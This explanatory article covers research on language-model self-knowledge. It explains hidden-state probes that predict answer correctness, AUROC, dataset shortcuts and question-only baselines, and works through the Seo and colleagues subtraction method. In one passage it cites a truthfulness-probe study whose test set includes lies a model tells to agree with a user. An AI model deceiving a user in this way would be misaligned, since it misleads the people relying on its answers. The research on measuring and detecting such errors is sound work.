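# Does a language model know what it knows? Telling self-knowledge from dataset shortcuts

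## What is tested when a model is said to know what it knows?

In research on language models, self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a model lacks a fact, it often writes a fluent wrong answer instead of stating that it doesn't know. Researchers call this a hallucination, and in much of the literature any wrong answer to a factual question counts as one. A model that could tell when it lacked a fact could decline to answer or look the fact up.

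Researchers have looked for this ability inside the model. They record the numbers the model computes while it reads a question, then train a much smaller program to predict from those numbers whether the answer will be right. The predictions are often good, but researchers disagree about what they show about the model, and the disagreement centers on details of how the test works.

### From a question to a marked answer

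A language model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at the question's last token can therefore carry information from the whole question. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state; larger models have more of both.

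To write, the model converts the final layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B. It picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Tests of self-knowledge mostly use the hidden states from just before the first pick, when the model has read the whole question and written nothing.

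The experimenter then compares the answer with a reference answer and records a correctness label, right or wrong. If the question asks for the official language of Italy and the reference is "Italian", an exact comparison would mark a correct full-sentence reply wrong. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead accepts any answer that contains the reference. A manual check found this rule correct in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in other languages. Other experimenters use a second language model to grade the answers.

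### The probe and its score

A detector is any procedure that predicts the correctness label. A probe is a type of detector, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states. It is separate from the model and does not change it.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built about the simplest probe there is. They put trivia questions to six open models, saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer. That gave them a hidden state and a correctness label for every question. They then averaged the hidden states of the questions the model got right (*μ*_true) and of those it got wrong (*μ*_false), and took the difference:

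*w* = *μ*_true − *μ*_false

For a new question with hidden state *h*, the score is the distance of *h* along the direction *w*, starting from the midpoint *μ* between the two averages:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

A high probe score predicts a correct answer. Only 160 questions were needed to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of nearly 50,000. The direction reflects whatever difference between the two groups of questions appears in the hidden states, even if that difference has nothing to do with stored knowledge.

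The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a plain meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, set out for radiology: the chance that a random diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. For a probe, it is the chance that a random question the model got right scores above a random question it got wrong. Take five invented questions:

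| Question | Probe's score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.7 | wrong |
| C | 0.6 | right |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.2 | wrong |

Pairing each of the three right answers (A, C and D) with each of the two wrong ones (B and E) gives six pairs. The probe scores A above both B and E, and scores C and D above E but below B. It therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Perfect ordering gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

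AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no cutoff, and halving every score would not change it. Always predicting the more common outcome doesn't raise AUROC either. A detector that predicted "right" for all five questions would be correct 60% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be a tie.

The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained reached AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on trivia questions held back from training. The same probes were close to useless on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60. Probes trained on other kinds of task can do better there. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict success in mathematics and programming before the model writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC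 of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for predictions based on prompt length alone.

Any errors in marking the answers carry over into all these figures. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two ways of marking the same answers: ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with the reference answer, and a language model acting as judge. Human annotators agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE, on a sample that deliberately included many answers where the two disagreed. The marking method can determine whether a detector appears to work. One simple detector, which treats improbable wording as a warning sign, had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE and 0.584 under the judge on a model's answers to real Google queries.

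### Before the answer or after it

Hallucination prediction applies a detector to the model's state before the model has written an answer, while hallucination detection applies it afterwards, when the answer is available.

Detection is often more useful in practice, but Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that prediction is the cleaner test of self-knowledge. A detector runs after the model has answered, so it can use the question and the answer as well as the model's state. Judging whether an answer fits a question is partly reading comprehension, which an outsider could do without access to the model. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length alone could match or beat elaborate detectors, even though length doesn't measure what a model knows.

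Prediction removes these cues but not the question, which the model has just encoded in the hidden state that the probe reads. Prediction suits only answers that a model recalls more or less at once, because when a problem needs many steps, much of what determines success happens during the writing. Seo and colleagues therefore limit their claims to recall of facts.

### Three different claims

"The model knows what it knows" combines three claims. First, the model has stored the knowledge, for example that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Second, its hidden states carry information about whether it has the knowledge, so a probe could distinguish a question about Australia's capital from one about a town absent from its training data. Third, the model itself uses that information or can report it, for instance by answering the first question confidently and saying "I don't know" to the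 second.

A model can have the knowledge a question requires and still answer incorrectly. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same hidden states, one that learned to predict the correct option and another that learned to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate, while the probe for the correct option picked it more often than the model did. Some of that advantage may come from the probe's training on correct answers. Still, a wrong answer is not enough to conclude that the model lacked relevant knowledge. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from probes that separate true statements from false ones in a model's early and middle layers.

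A model can carry much more information than it reports. Besides training probes, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked each model how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.502, about chance, while the probe on the same model reached 0.804. None of the six models' stated confidence scored above 0.65 on trivia. On simple sums, however, the largest model's stated confidence scored 0.913 and beat the trivia-trained probe. So what a model can report depends on the model and the task, and probably on how it is asked.

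Some evidence suggests that models do act on such information. Some models replied "I don't know" without being told to, and the probe gave those questions low scores, lower than questions the models tried and got wrong. That fits the idea that one internal signal drives both the probe's score and the refusal. However, the experimenters had counted "I don't know" as wrong when they trained the probe, which would lower those scores anyway. The correlation also can't show whether the model uses the direction that the probe finds, which Kazei calls "a separate question". In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of work on models' monitoring of their own processing, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report mixed findings on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, and add that models often fail to act on predictive information even when it is present.

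A probe's AUROC is direct evidence only about the claim concerning hidden states, and it does not show what kind of information those states carry.

### The 2022 result and the doubt that came with it

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and introduced two measures that later papers still use.

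The first measure, P(True), is the probability that a model gives to "True" when it sees a question again with its own earlier answer proposed and has to choose between "True" and "False". This is a form of detection, since an answer already exists. It concerns a fact about the world, because whether George Washington was the first US president does not depend on who proposed him. The larger models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well this way. They did better on short-answer tasks when they first saw several of their own attempts at the same question.

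P(IK), short for "I know", is closer to self-knowledge. It is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, with no particular answer on the table, so it belongs to prediction. Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models to produce it:

1. For each trivia question the model wrote 30 answers, drawing its words at random according to its own probabilities, and a string comparison marked each one.
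2. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The mixture taught the model a probability and not just a verdict.
3. The researchers added a small extra output, a value head, which gives a probability at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the whole model.

P(IK) shows what a model can learn to report about itself, which may be more than it was using before the last step. Because that step altered the model, P(IK) is not strictly a probe.

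The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. When trained on trivia alone, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on filling in the missing last word of a passage. P(IK) also changed with the material in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. A predictor relying on a fixed list of hard topics could not have produced that jump, although a careful outside reader could also have seen that the article contained the answer.

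In a footnote, the researchers raised the possibility that the model had learned to judge how hard a question is in general, not whether it knew the answer itself. They addressed this only in part, by comparing two differently trained models, and found a small difference in the direction they hoped for. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found some support for this doubt when they trained a rival detector on the text of the trivia questions, with no access to the answering model's hidden states. It beat their probe on held-out trivia for five of the six models, though it did worse on most other datasets.

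An example from Seo and colleagues shows how this can happen. It involves a model that has read a lot of science and little history. In invented figures, the model gets 80 of 100 science questions right and 20 of 100 history questions. A detector that has learned only that the model gets history questions wrong gives every science question the same high score and every history question the same low one. If a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, the chance that the right one comes from science and the wrong one from history is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. In another 32% of pairs, both come from the same subject and tie, and counting each tie as half adds 0.16. The AUROC is 0.80, about what the trivia probes achieved, so the model appears to know its limits. But the detector still predicts wrong answers to questions about Abraham Lincoln, a historical subject this model happens to know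 well, and its AUROC among the history questions alone is 0.5.

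## How can a detector succeed from the question alone?

How well a detector like the one in the science-and-history example scores depends on how far the model's success differs between subjects. When a detector only sorts questions into two groups, one where it predicts right answers and one where it predicts wrong ones, its score is

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (*R* − *W*)

where *R* is the share of all right answers that fall in the first group, and *W* is the share of all wrong answers that do. In that example *R* is 0.8 and *W* is 0.2, which gives 0.80 again. If the model got 60% of science and 40% of history right, the AUROC would be 0.60.

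A probe can exploit the same pattern because a hidden state encodes what the question is about. Such a pattern is a shortcut, meaning it lets a detector score well without having the ability being tested. Seo and colleagues found several shortcuts in hallucination-prediction datasets, some in the questions and some in the answer keys.

### Topic and format

One of those datasets is ParaRel, a collection of short factual prompts sorted into 31 categories, such as a person's field of work. Llama-3-8B's success rates by category tend toward 0 or 1 rather than one half, so the category alone predicts the label well.

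Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, measured how well the type of task alone predicts hallucinations in RAGTruth, a dataset in which models work from supplied source material and human annotators mark whatever the models made up. It has three tasks, and Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into prose, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising. A rule that predicts a hallucination in every data-to-prose response and no others had an AUROC of 0.71. Three published detectors that use the model's internal states scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

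The best of them, ReDeEP, performs much worse when each task is scored separately. One version scored 0.73 overall but 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40, worse than chance, on data-to-prose. The data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a machine-readable format, and a simple probe could identify them from the hidden states without error. A plain logistic regression on hidden states retained some signal within tasks, scoring 0.80 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 on each task. These detectors ran after the model had responded, so that remaining signal could come from the response as well as from the model's state.

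The form of a question matters too. Mintaka is a set of trivia questions written by crowd workers, and Seo and colleagues give Llama-3-8B's success rate for each type of answer:

| Type of answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.73 |
| Text string | 0.63 |
| Date | 0.60 |
| Named entity | 0.55 |
| Number | 0.40 |

On an equal mix of yes-or-no and numerical questions, a detector that could only tell the two types apart would have an AUROC of about 0.67.

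Yes-or-no questions also make the label less reliable, since a coin flip gets half of them right. If the model guesses at random whenever it lacks the answer, a success rate of 73% would mean that it knew about 46% of the answers and guessed another 27% correctly. More than a third of its "right" labels would then come from luck, which even perfect self-knowledge could not predict. HotpotQA and HaluEval, two other common datasets, also include questions with only two possible answers.

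General difficulty could also be a shortcut, since some questions are hard for every model. Seo and colleagues expect difficulty to matter less within a single dataset, where questions tend to be similarly complex.

### Incomplete and outdated answer keys

Topic and format reflect real differences in how often the model succeeds. Other shortcuts come from grading errors. For example, ParaRel includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the answer key accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but is labeled wrong. Many people have worked in more than one field, so a detector trained on these labels can learn to predict failure whenever a question asks about someone's field of work. That would raise the detector's score, but only because the answer key is incomplete.

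SimpleQuestions has a more extreme form of the same problem. One of its questions asks for a TV action show, and the answer key lists only *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. Mintaka mostly avoids this by adding details until only one answer fits. For example, one question asks for the director of *Goodfellas* who also studied film at New York University.

Questions about the present cause a related problem. The answer to "How old is Barack Obama?" changes every year, and a language model can't reliably tell today's date. Seo and colleagues found time-sensitive questions in HaluEval, Mintaka and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions). They expect that models tend to get the time-sensitive questions wrong. If so, a detector could score well by recognizing phrases such as "how old" and "most recent".

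A detector that has learned that a model is bad at history is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model's answers, even if it isn't measuring self-knowledge. But if it has learned the gaps in ParaRel's answer key, it is useless anywhere else, and its score should fall as soon as someone corrects the key.

### Questions that nobody can answer

One well-known test of self-knowledge relies almost entirely on question-side information, meaning what an outsider could learn from the question without access to the model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. The unanswerable ones came from websites such as Quora, and the researchers kept only those that three analysts, working separately, all judged unanswerable. Some have no scientifically agreed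 answer ("Are we alone in the universe"), while others are philosophical, speculative or matters of taste, or leave out information needed for a calculation. The answerable ones came from existing datasets whose answers are in Wikipedia. A model does well if it expresses uncertainty about the first group and not about the second.

Seo and colleagues object that the labels don't depend on who is answering. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable whether the respondent is a small model, a large one or a person, and regardless of how much they know about mountains. Separating such questions from ordinary factual ones takes reading comprehension, and a careful reader could do it without knowing which model was going to answer.

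Yin and colleagues defended the design by arguing that models train on Wikipedia and so plausibly have the knowledge that the answerable questions require. Their own results count against this, since GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of those questions correctly and the small model text-ada-001 only 2.48%.

The scoring also favours a model that answers confidently and wrongly over one that admits it lacks a fact. It uses F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable (precision) with the share of unanswerable questions that the model flags (recall). A GPT-4 with perfect self-knowledge would flag all 1,032 unanswerable questions, but also the 57% of answerable ones it would get wrong, about 1,340 more. Its precision would be 44% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of about 61%. The real GPT-4 scored 75.47%, so perfect self-knowledge would have lowered its score. This calculation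 is rough because GPT-4's error rate and F1 both come from a sample of only 100 questions, but better figures would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

SelfAware usefully measures whether a model declines to invent an answer when none exists, and it is still used for that. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes it as a self-knowledge benchmark and reports only how often a model refuses the unanswerable questions. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on this measure.

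### When the prompt contains the answer

In some datasets, the most useful clue is an answer that the experimenters supplied. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put answer text into the prompt: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. The model reads a correct answer and a hallucinated one instead of writing its own. In HaluEval, ChatGPT produced the answer pairs. A label from this procedure records which text is false but not whether the model would have answered correctly, so it is poor evidence of what the model knows.

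The true and false answers also differ in wording. To test how well wording alone separates them, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares the words of the two answers and uses nothing from the model. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their probe, DRIFT, which tracks how hidden states change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval. When they had the model write its own answers to the same questions, its AUROC fell to 0.62.

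The results were mixed on the other two datasets, which use answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, which covers several subjects, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both reached 0.91, and most other methods did much worse. That looks like a real success for probes, although the word-comparison baseline still scored 0.77. On RAGTruth, all but one of the methods scored between 0.39 and 0.57. The exception, which measures how much hidden states vary across repeated answers, scored 0.78 in the results table, but the paper's text says every method scored 0.57 or below.

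SAPLMA scored 0.46 on RAGTruth in this comparison, against 0.70 in the one by Dubanowska and colleagues. The two groups used different models, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their 500 examples as news and question answering. If they left out the data-to-prose task, they also removed the shortcut that inflated the scores in Dubanowska and colleagues' comparison.

The text of an answer can reveal whether it is wrong, even when the model writes the answer itself. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models for the catalogue number of a cybersecurity technique or weakness, given its name and description, and counted a response as wrong if it included a number that does not exist. A classifier given only the numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's responses had an AUROC of 0.98, though the same numbers could appear in both training and test data, so it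 could partly memorise the fake ones. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.94, but adding it to a baseline built from the prompt, the response and the model's output probabilities raised the AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991.

On multiple-choice questions the hidden states added more, 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama tends to explain its choices, and the gain for Llama shrank to 0.04 when the baseline also used those explanations, so how much a probe seems to add depends on how good the baseline is.

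### Partial-input baselines

Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The answer should depend on both sentences. In 2018, two groups tested this by training classifiers on the hypothesis alone. A classifier that sees only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline.

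Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that a simple text classifier correctly labeled 67% of SNLI, a leading dataset, without access to the premises. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a premise, such as one about two dogs running through a field, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For contradictions, they often used negations or words such as "sleeping", which rules out most activities. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses were longer, often because the worker had added a purpose or a cause.

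Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing on ten datasets. On six of them, their classifier beat the score from always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it also beat the best published result from systems that read both sentences.

A question-only baseline applies this idea to self-knowledge. It is a detector trained on the model's correctness labels, but its input is the question alone, without the model's states. The text detector that beat most of the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues was this kind of baseline. The analogy isn't perfect, because a hypothesis alone should reveal almost nothing about the right label, whereas some questions are harder than others. A question-only baseline can therefore score above 0.5 even on a well-made dataset, but its score still shows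 how well a detector can do without information about the model's state.

Success from the question alone doesn't show that a particular probe gets its score the same way. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) puts it, success with partial input shows that "a cue exists, not that models use it". Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence of use by splitting the test questions into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three systems given the full input scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests heavy reliance on the cues, though the second group may also be harder for other reasons. A more direct method, used in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), is to edit the input and see whether the prediction changes as it should.

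Removing the easy examples doesn't solve the problem either. If you remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only in entailments and neutral cases, so it becomes a clue to those labels.

A weak baseline is even easier to misread than a strong one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by planting meaningless code words in SNLI, one in each premise and one in each hypothesis. The pair of words determines the label:

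| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. A premise-only or hypothesis-only baseline therefore learns nothing from the code words, but a system given both sentences can get every example right without understanding either sentence.

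Something similar happens in the real data. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the examples that had looked free of shortcuts. In one of these, the hypothesis was about a crying boy, and the only word the classifier saw from the premise was "camera". People in the training captions tend to smile at cameras, which would explain why the classifier correctly labelled the example a contradiction.

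A question-only baseline is given the whole question, so it is less likely to miss a clue for lack of text, but it could still be too weak to learn the clue. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case. The builders of SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, selected wrong options that fooled a set of simple classifiers, but a much stronger model, BERT, then solved the dataset easily. Likewise, a small text classifier might detect that a question is about history but not that the person it names is obscure. A score near 0.5 therefore rules out only the shortcuts the baseline could learn.

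### Testing on unseen topics

Training a detector on some topics and testing it on others can also reveal shortcuts. The new topics still differ in difficulty, but the detector hasn't had a chance to learn which ones are hard. Seo and colleagues did this with ParaRel, training on 15 categories and testing on the other 16. The AUROC of their probe on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.888 to 0.703, while that of a question-only baseline fell from 0.826 to 0.576. The baseline lost about three-quarters of its lead over chance, and the probe lost about half.

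The drop shows that much of the original performance depended on patterns specific to the training topics, so anyone using such a detector on new material should expect the lower figure. Dubanowska and colleagues saw a steeper fall when they trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, where overall scores were between 0.48 and 0.55. They took this as evidence that the detectors had relied on features of the task or dataset.

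But a real internal signal could also fail to transfer. Most of the evidence comes from work on a related problem, training probes to separate true statements from false ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that models represent truthfulness in different directions for different tasks. If that is right, a probe trained on one task would miss a signal that was present in another. The choice of layer can also matter. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning that they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. Probes from the middle layers worked on both the simple and the negated statements.

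Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that, in general, a probe's failure to transfer is weak evidence that no general truth direction exists. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical, but nearly failed on lies told to agree with a user, scoring about 0.55. Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the hidden states contained at least one general direction that the narrower training had not found. A sceptic could reply that this probe had trained on every kind of lie it was tested on, whereas the original test was meant to use an unfamiliar kind. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute all of a drop like the one on ParaRel to the removal of shortcuts.

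A good score on new topics doesn't prove self-knowledge either, because some shortcuts work across topics. A detector that has learned to expect the model to answer yes-or-no questions correctly can apply that rule to any subject. On ParaRel's unseen categories, the question-only baseline still did somewhat better than chance.

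## How is the advantage over a question-only baseline measured?

Testing a detector on new topics lowers its score but doesn't show how much of the remaining score comes from the question. Seo and colleagues estimate this by training a question-only baseline on the same correctness labels as the probe and subtracting its score from the probe's. They treat the difference, the probe's advantage, as the part of its performance that reflects self-knowledge.

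### Two kinds of information in one hidden state

The method assumes that a hidden state mixes question-side information, such as the topic, with model-side information. Model-side information is specific to the model that answers and includes whether it has the fact and how confident it is. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes nearly the same split, between a "public" part that any model reading the question could access and a "private" part that includes whether the model retrieved the fact from memory.

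Seo and colleagues define self-awareness as predicting the correctness label from model-side information alone. The first version of their paper was titled *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025). Later versions kept the definition but changed "self-awareness" to "genuine awareness" in the title. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists the paper as *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction*.

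Nobody knows how to separate a hidden state into these two parts. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a single number may contain some of both. Seo and colleagues therefore estimate the question-side contribution with a separate model that has no access to Llama.

### The subtraction

The separate model is sBERT (Sentence-BERT), a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning but does not write answers. It has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Llama-3-8B. Seo and colleagues assume that it captures simple properties such as topic about as well as Llama does, but is too small to know many facts. The procedure has four steps:

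1. Llama answers every question, and the experimenters mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They take Llama's hidden state from the point where the answer begins and train a probe, a small three-layer neural network, to predict the mark. They use whichever of Llama's layers gives the best accuracy on a separate validation set.
3. They run the same questions through sBERT and train a second network of the same design on its vectors. This network also has to predict whether Llama was right.
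4. They score both networks on test questions and subtract.

The baseline predicts that Llama will fail on a question when Llama did badly on similar questions in the training set. Whether sBERT could answer the question itself doesn't affect the prediction.

The formulas need a little notation. Let *h* be Llama's hidden state, *h*_Q and *h*_M its question-side and model-side information, and *e* the vector from sBERT. A(·) is the score that a classifier achieves with a given input. The method assumes that the two contributions roughly add up:

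A(*h*) ≈ A(*h*_Q) + A(*h*_M)

so the model-side contribution is

A(*h*_M) ≈ A(*h*) − A(*h*_Q)

The experimenters can't measure A(*h*_Q) directly, so they substitute the baseline's score:

A(*h*_Q) ≈ A(*e*) = AQE

AQE stands for Approximate Question-side Effect. Putting these together gives

advantage = A(*h*) − AQE

A(*h*_M) is an increase in AUROC, not an AUROC itself. A detector with only useless information would have an AUROC of 0.5, whereas adding useless information to a hidden state would give an advantage of zero.

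Seo and colleagues present the subtraction as a special case of Shapley analysis, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A full Shapley value averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. With two kinds of information, it would average what model-side information adds to question-side information with what model-side information achieves alone. The advantage includes only the first quantity, because nobody can isolate the model-side information and score it alone. The subtraction also assumes that the contributions are additive and that sBERT is a fair substitute, and critics can dispute both assumptions.

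### The baseline's scores on six datasets

Seo and colleagues computed AQE for Llama-3-8B on five datasets of short factual questions and on Explain, their own long-answer dataset. Explain contains requests such as "Please give me an explanation about 'Simone Biles'".

| Dataset | Llama's answers right | AQE (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 54.3% | 0.826 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 0.701 |
| Explain | 31.6% | 0.694 |
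| HaluEval | 37.5% | 0.684 |
| SimpleQuestions | 19.1% | 0.681 |
| Mintaka | 55.0% | 0.667 |

On all six datasets, a detector could reach an AUROC of at least 0.667 without any information from Llama's states, so a probe that scores 0.70 on one of them is weak evidence of self-knowledge. On ParaRel, even a score of 0.80 would be weak evidence.

The paper also reports AQE as accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Because this always exceeds the share of answers that Llama got right, the paper concludes that the baseline learned more than which label was common. But Llama was usually wrong on most of these datasets, so the baseline should be compared with always predicting "wrong". It is more accurate than that on the five short-answer datasets, though by only about two percentage points on SimpleQuestions. On Explain, the baseline's accuracy is 65.7%, but one table gives the share of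 wrong answers as 68.4% and another as 57.7%, so it is unclear whether the baseline does better there.

### ParaRel, worked through

On ParaRel's familiar topics, the probe scores 0.8876 and the baseline 0.8261:

0.8876 − 0.8261 = 0.0615

The question-only baseline achieves 84% of the probe's lead over chance (0.3261 out of 0.3876) without using Llama's states. The probe's score alone is therefore not good evidence that Llama has an excellent sense of what it knows.

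When the test topics are ones that neither network saw in training, the probe scores 0.7034 and the baseline 0.5755:

0.7034 − 0.5755 = 0.1279

The probe's score has fallen by 0.184 and the baseline's by 0.251, so the probe's advantage over the baseline has doubled. The baseline's lead over chance is now only 37% of the probe's.

The earlier example of a model that is good at science and bad at history shows how this can happen. A detector that used only the subject had an AUROC of 0.80, because it ordered 64% of pairs correctly and tied on the 32% that came from the same subject. Suppose a second detector uses the subject plus an internal signal that orders three-quarters of those same-subject pairs correctly. Its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.24, or 0.88, so its advantage is 0.08.

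On history questions alone, the first detector can't distinguish between the questions and falls to 0.5. The second can use only its internal signal and drops from 0.88 to 0.75. Its advantage over the first nevertheless grows from 0.08 to 0.25, even though the internal signal is exactly as good as before. The advantage was smaller before because the subject alone already sorted most pairs correctly, which left little for the internal signal to add.

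Seo and colleagues interpret the larger advantage on controlled datasets as a sign that the probe makes more use of model-side information once shortcuts are weaker. The ParaRel results can be explained without such an increase. On familiar topics, the baseline is 0.174 short of a perfect score, and the probe closes 35% of that gap. On unseen topics, the baseline is 0.425 short, and the probe closes 30%. By this measure, the probe's contribution beyond the baseline hardly changed.

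### Controlling for question type and topic

Seo and colleagues made controlled versions of four datasets. They removed yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka and comparison questions from HotpotQA. Comparison questions ask either for a yes or no, or for a choice between two given options. They also split Mintaka and Explain by topic, training on books, films, music and sports and testing on history, geography, politics and video games. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, with each advantage recalculated from the scores beside it.

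| Dataset and version | Probe | Baseline (AQE) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka, original | 0.7709 | 0.6667 | 0.1042 |
| Mintaka, types removed | 0.7570 | 0.6406 | 0.1164 |
| Mintaka, types removed, unseen topics | 0.7279 | 0.6162 | 0.1117 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.8058 | 0.7014 | 0.1044 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons removed | 0.7317 | 0.5537 | 0.1780 |
| ParaRel, original | 0.8876 | 0.8261 | 0.0615 |
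| ParaRel, unseen topics | 0.7034 | 0.5755 | 0.1279 |
| Explain, original | 0.8468 | 0.6940 | 0.1528 |
| Explain, unseen topics | 0.6855 | 0.6189 | 0.0666 |

The controls lower AQE on every dataset, so topic and question type were helping the baseline. But AQE always stays above 0.5, and Seo and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to shortcuts they have not identified.

Two of these advantages differ from the printed ones. For the original Mintaka, the paper gives 0.0854, which implies a baseline AUROC of 0.6855. That value is not among the AUROCs in the paper's baseline table, but it is the baseline's accuracy on HaluEval, so someone may have copied the wrong cell. For the original HotpotQA, the paper gives 0.1221, which implies a baseline AUROC of 0.6837. That is the baseline's AUROC on HaluEval, and a second table also has the HaluEval AUROC and accuracy in its HotpotQA column. A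 few other printed advantages are off by exactly 0.01.

The corrections matter most for Mintaka. In the printed figures, removing question types raises the probe's advantage from 0.085 to 0.116. In the corrected figures, the advantage starts at 0.104, so the gain is only about 0.01. On HotpotQA, the correction makes the gain larger. The evidence that controls increase the advantage is therefore strong for HotpotQA and ParaRel but weak for Mintaka.

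Explain contradicts the pattern. The paper describes the trends on Explain as similar, but the advantage falls by more than half on unseen topics. With the larger Llama-3-70B it also falls, from 0.160 to 0.089. The probe may have learned patterns specific to the training topics that sBERT missed, in which case some of the original advantage came from the questions. Or the internal signs of a good long answer may differ between topics.

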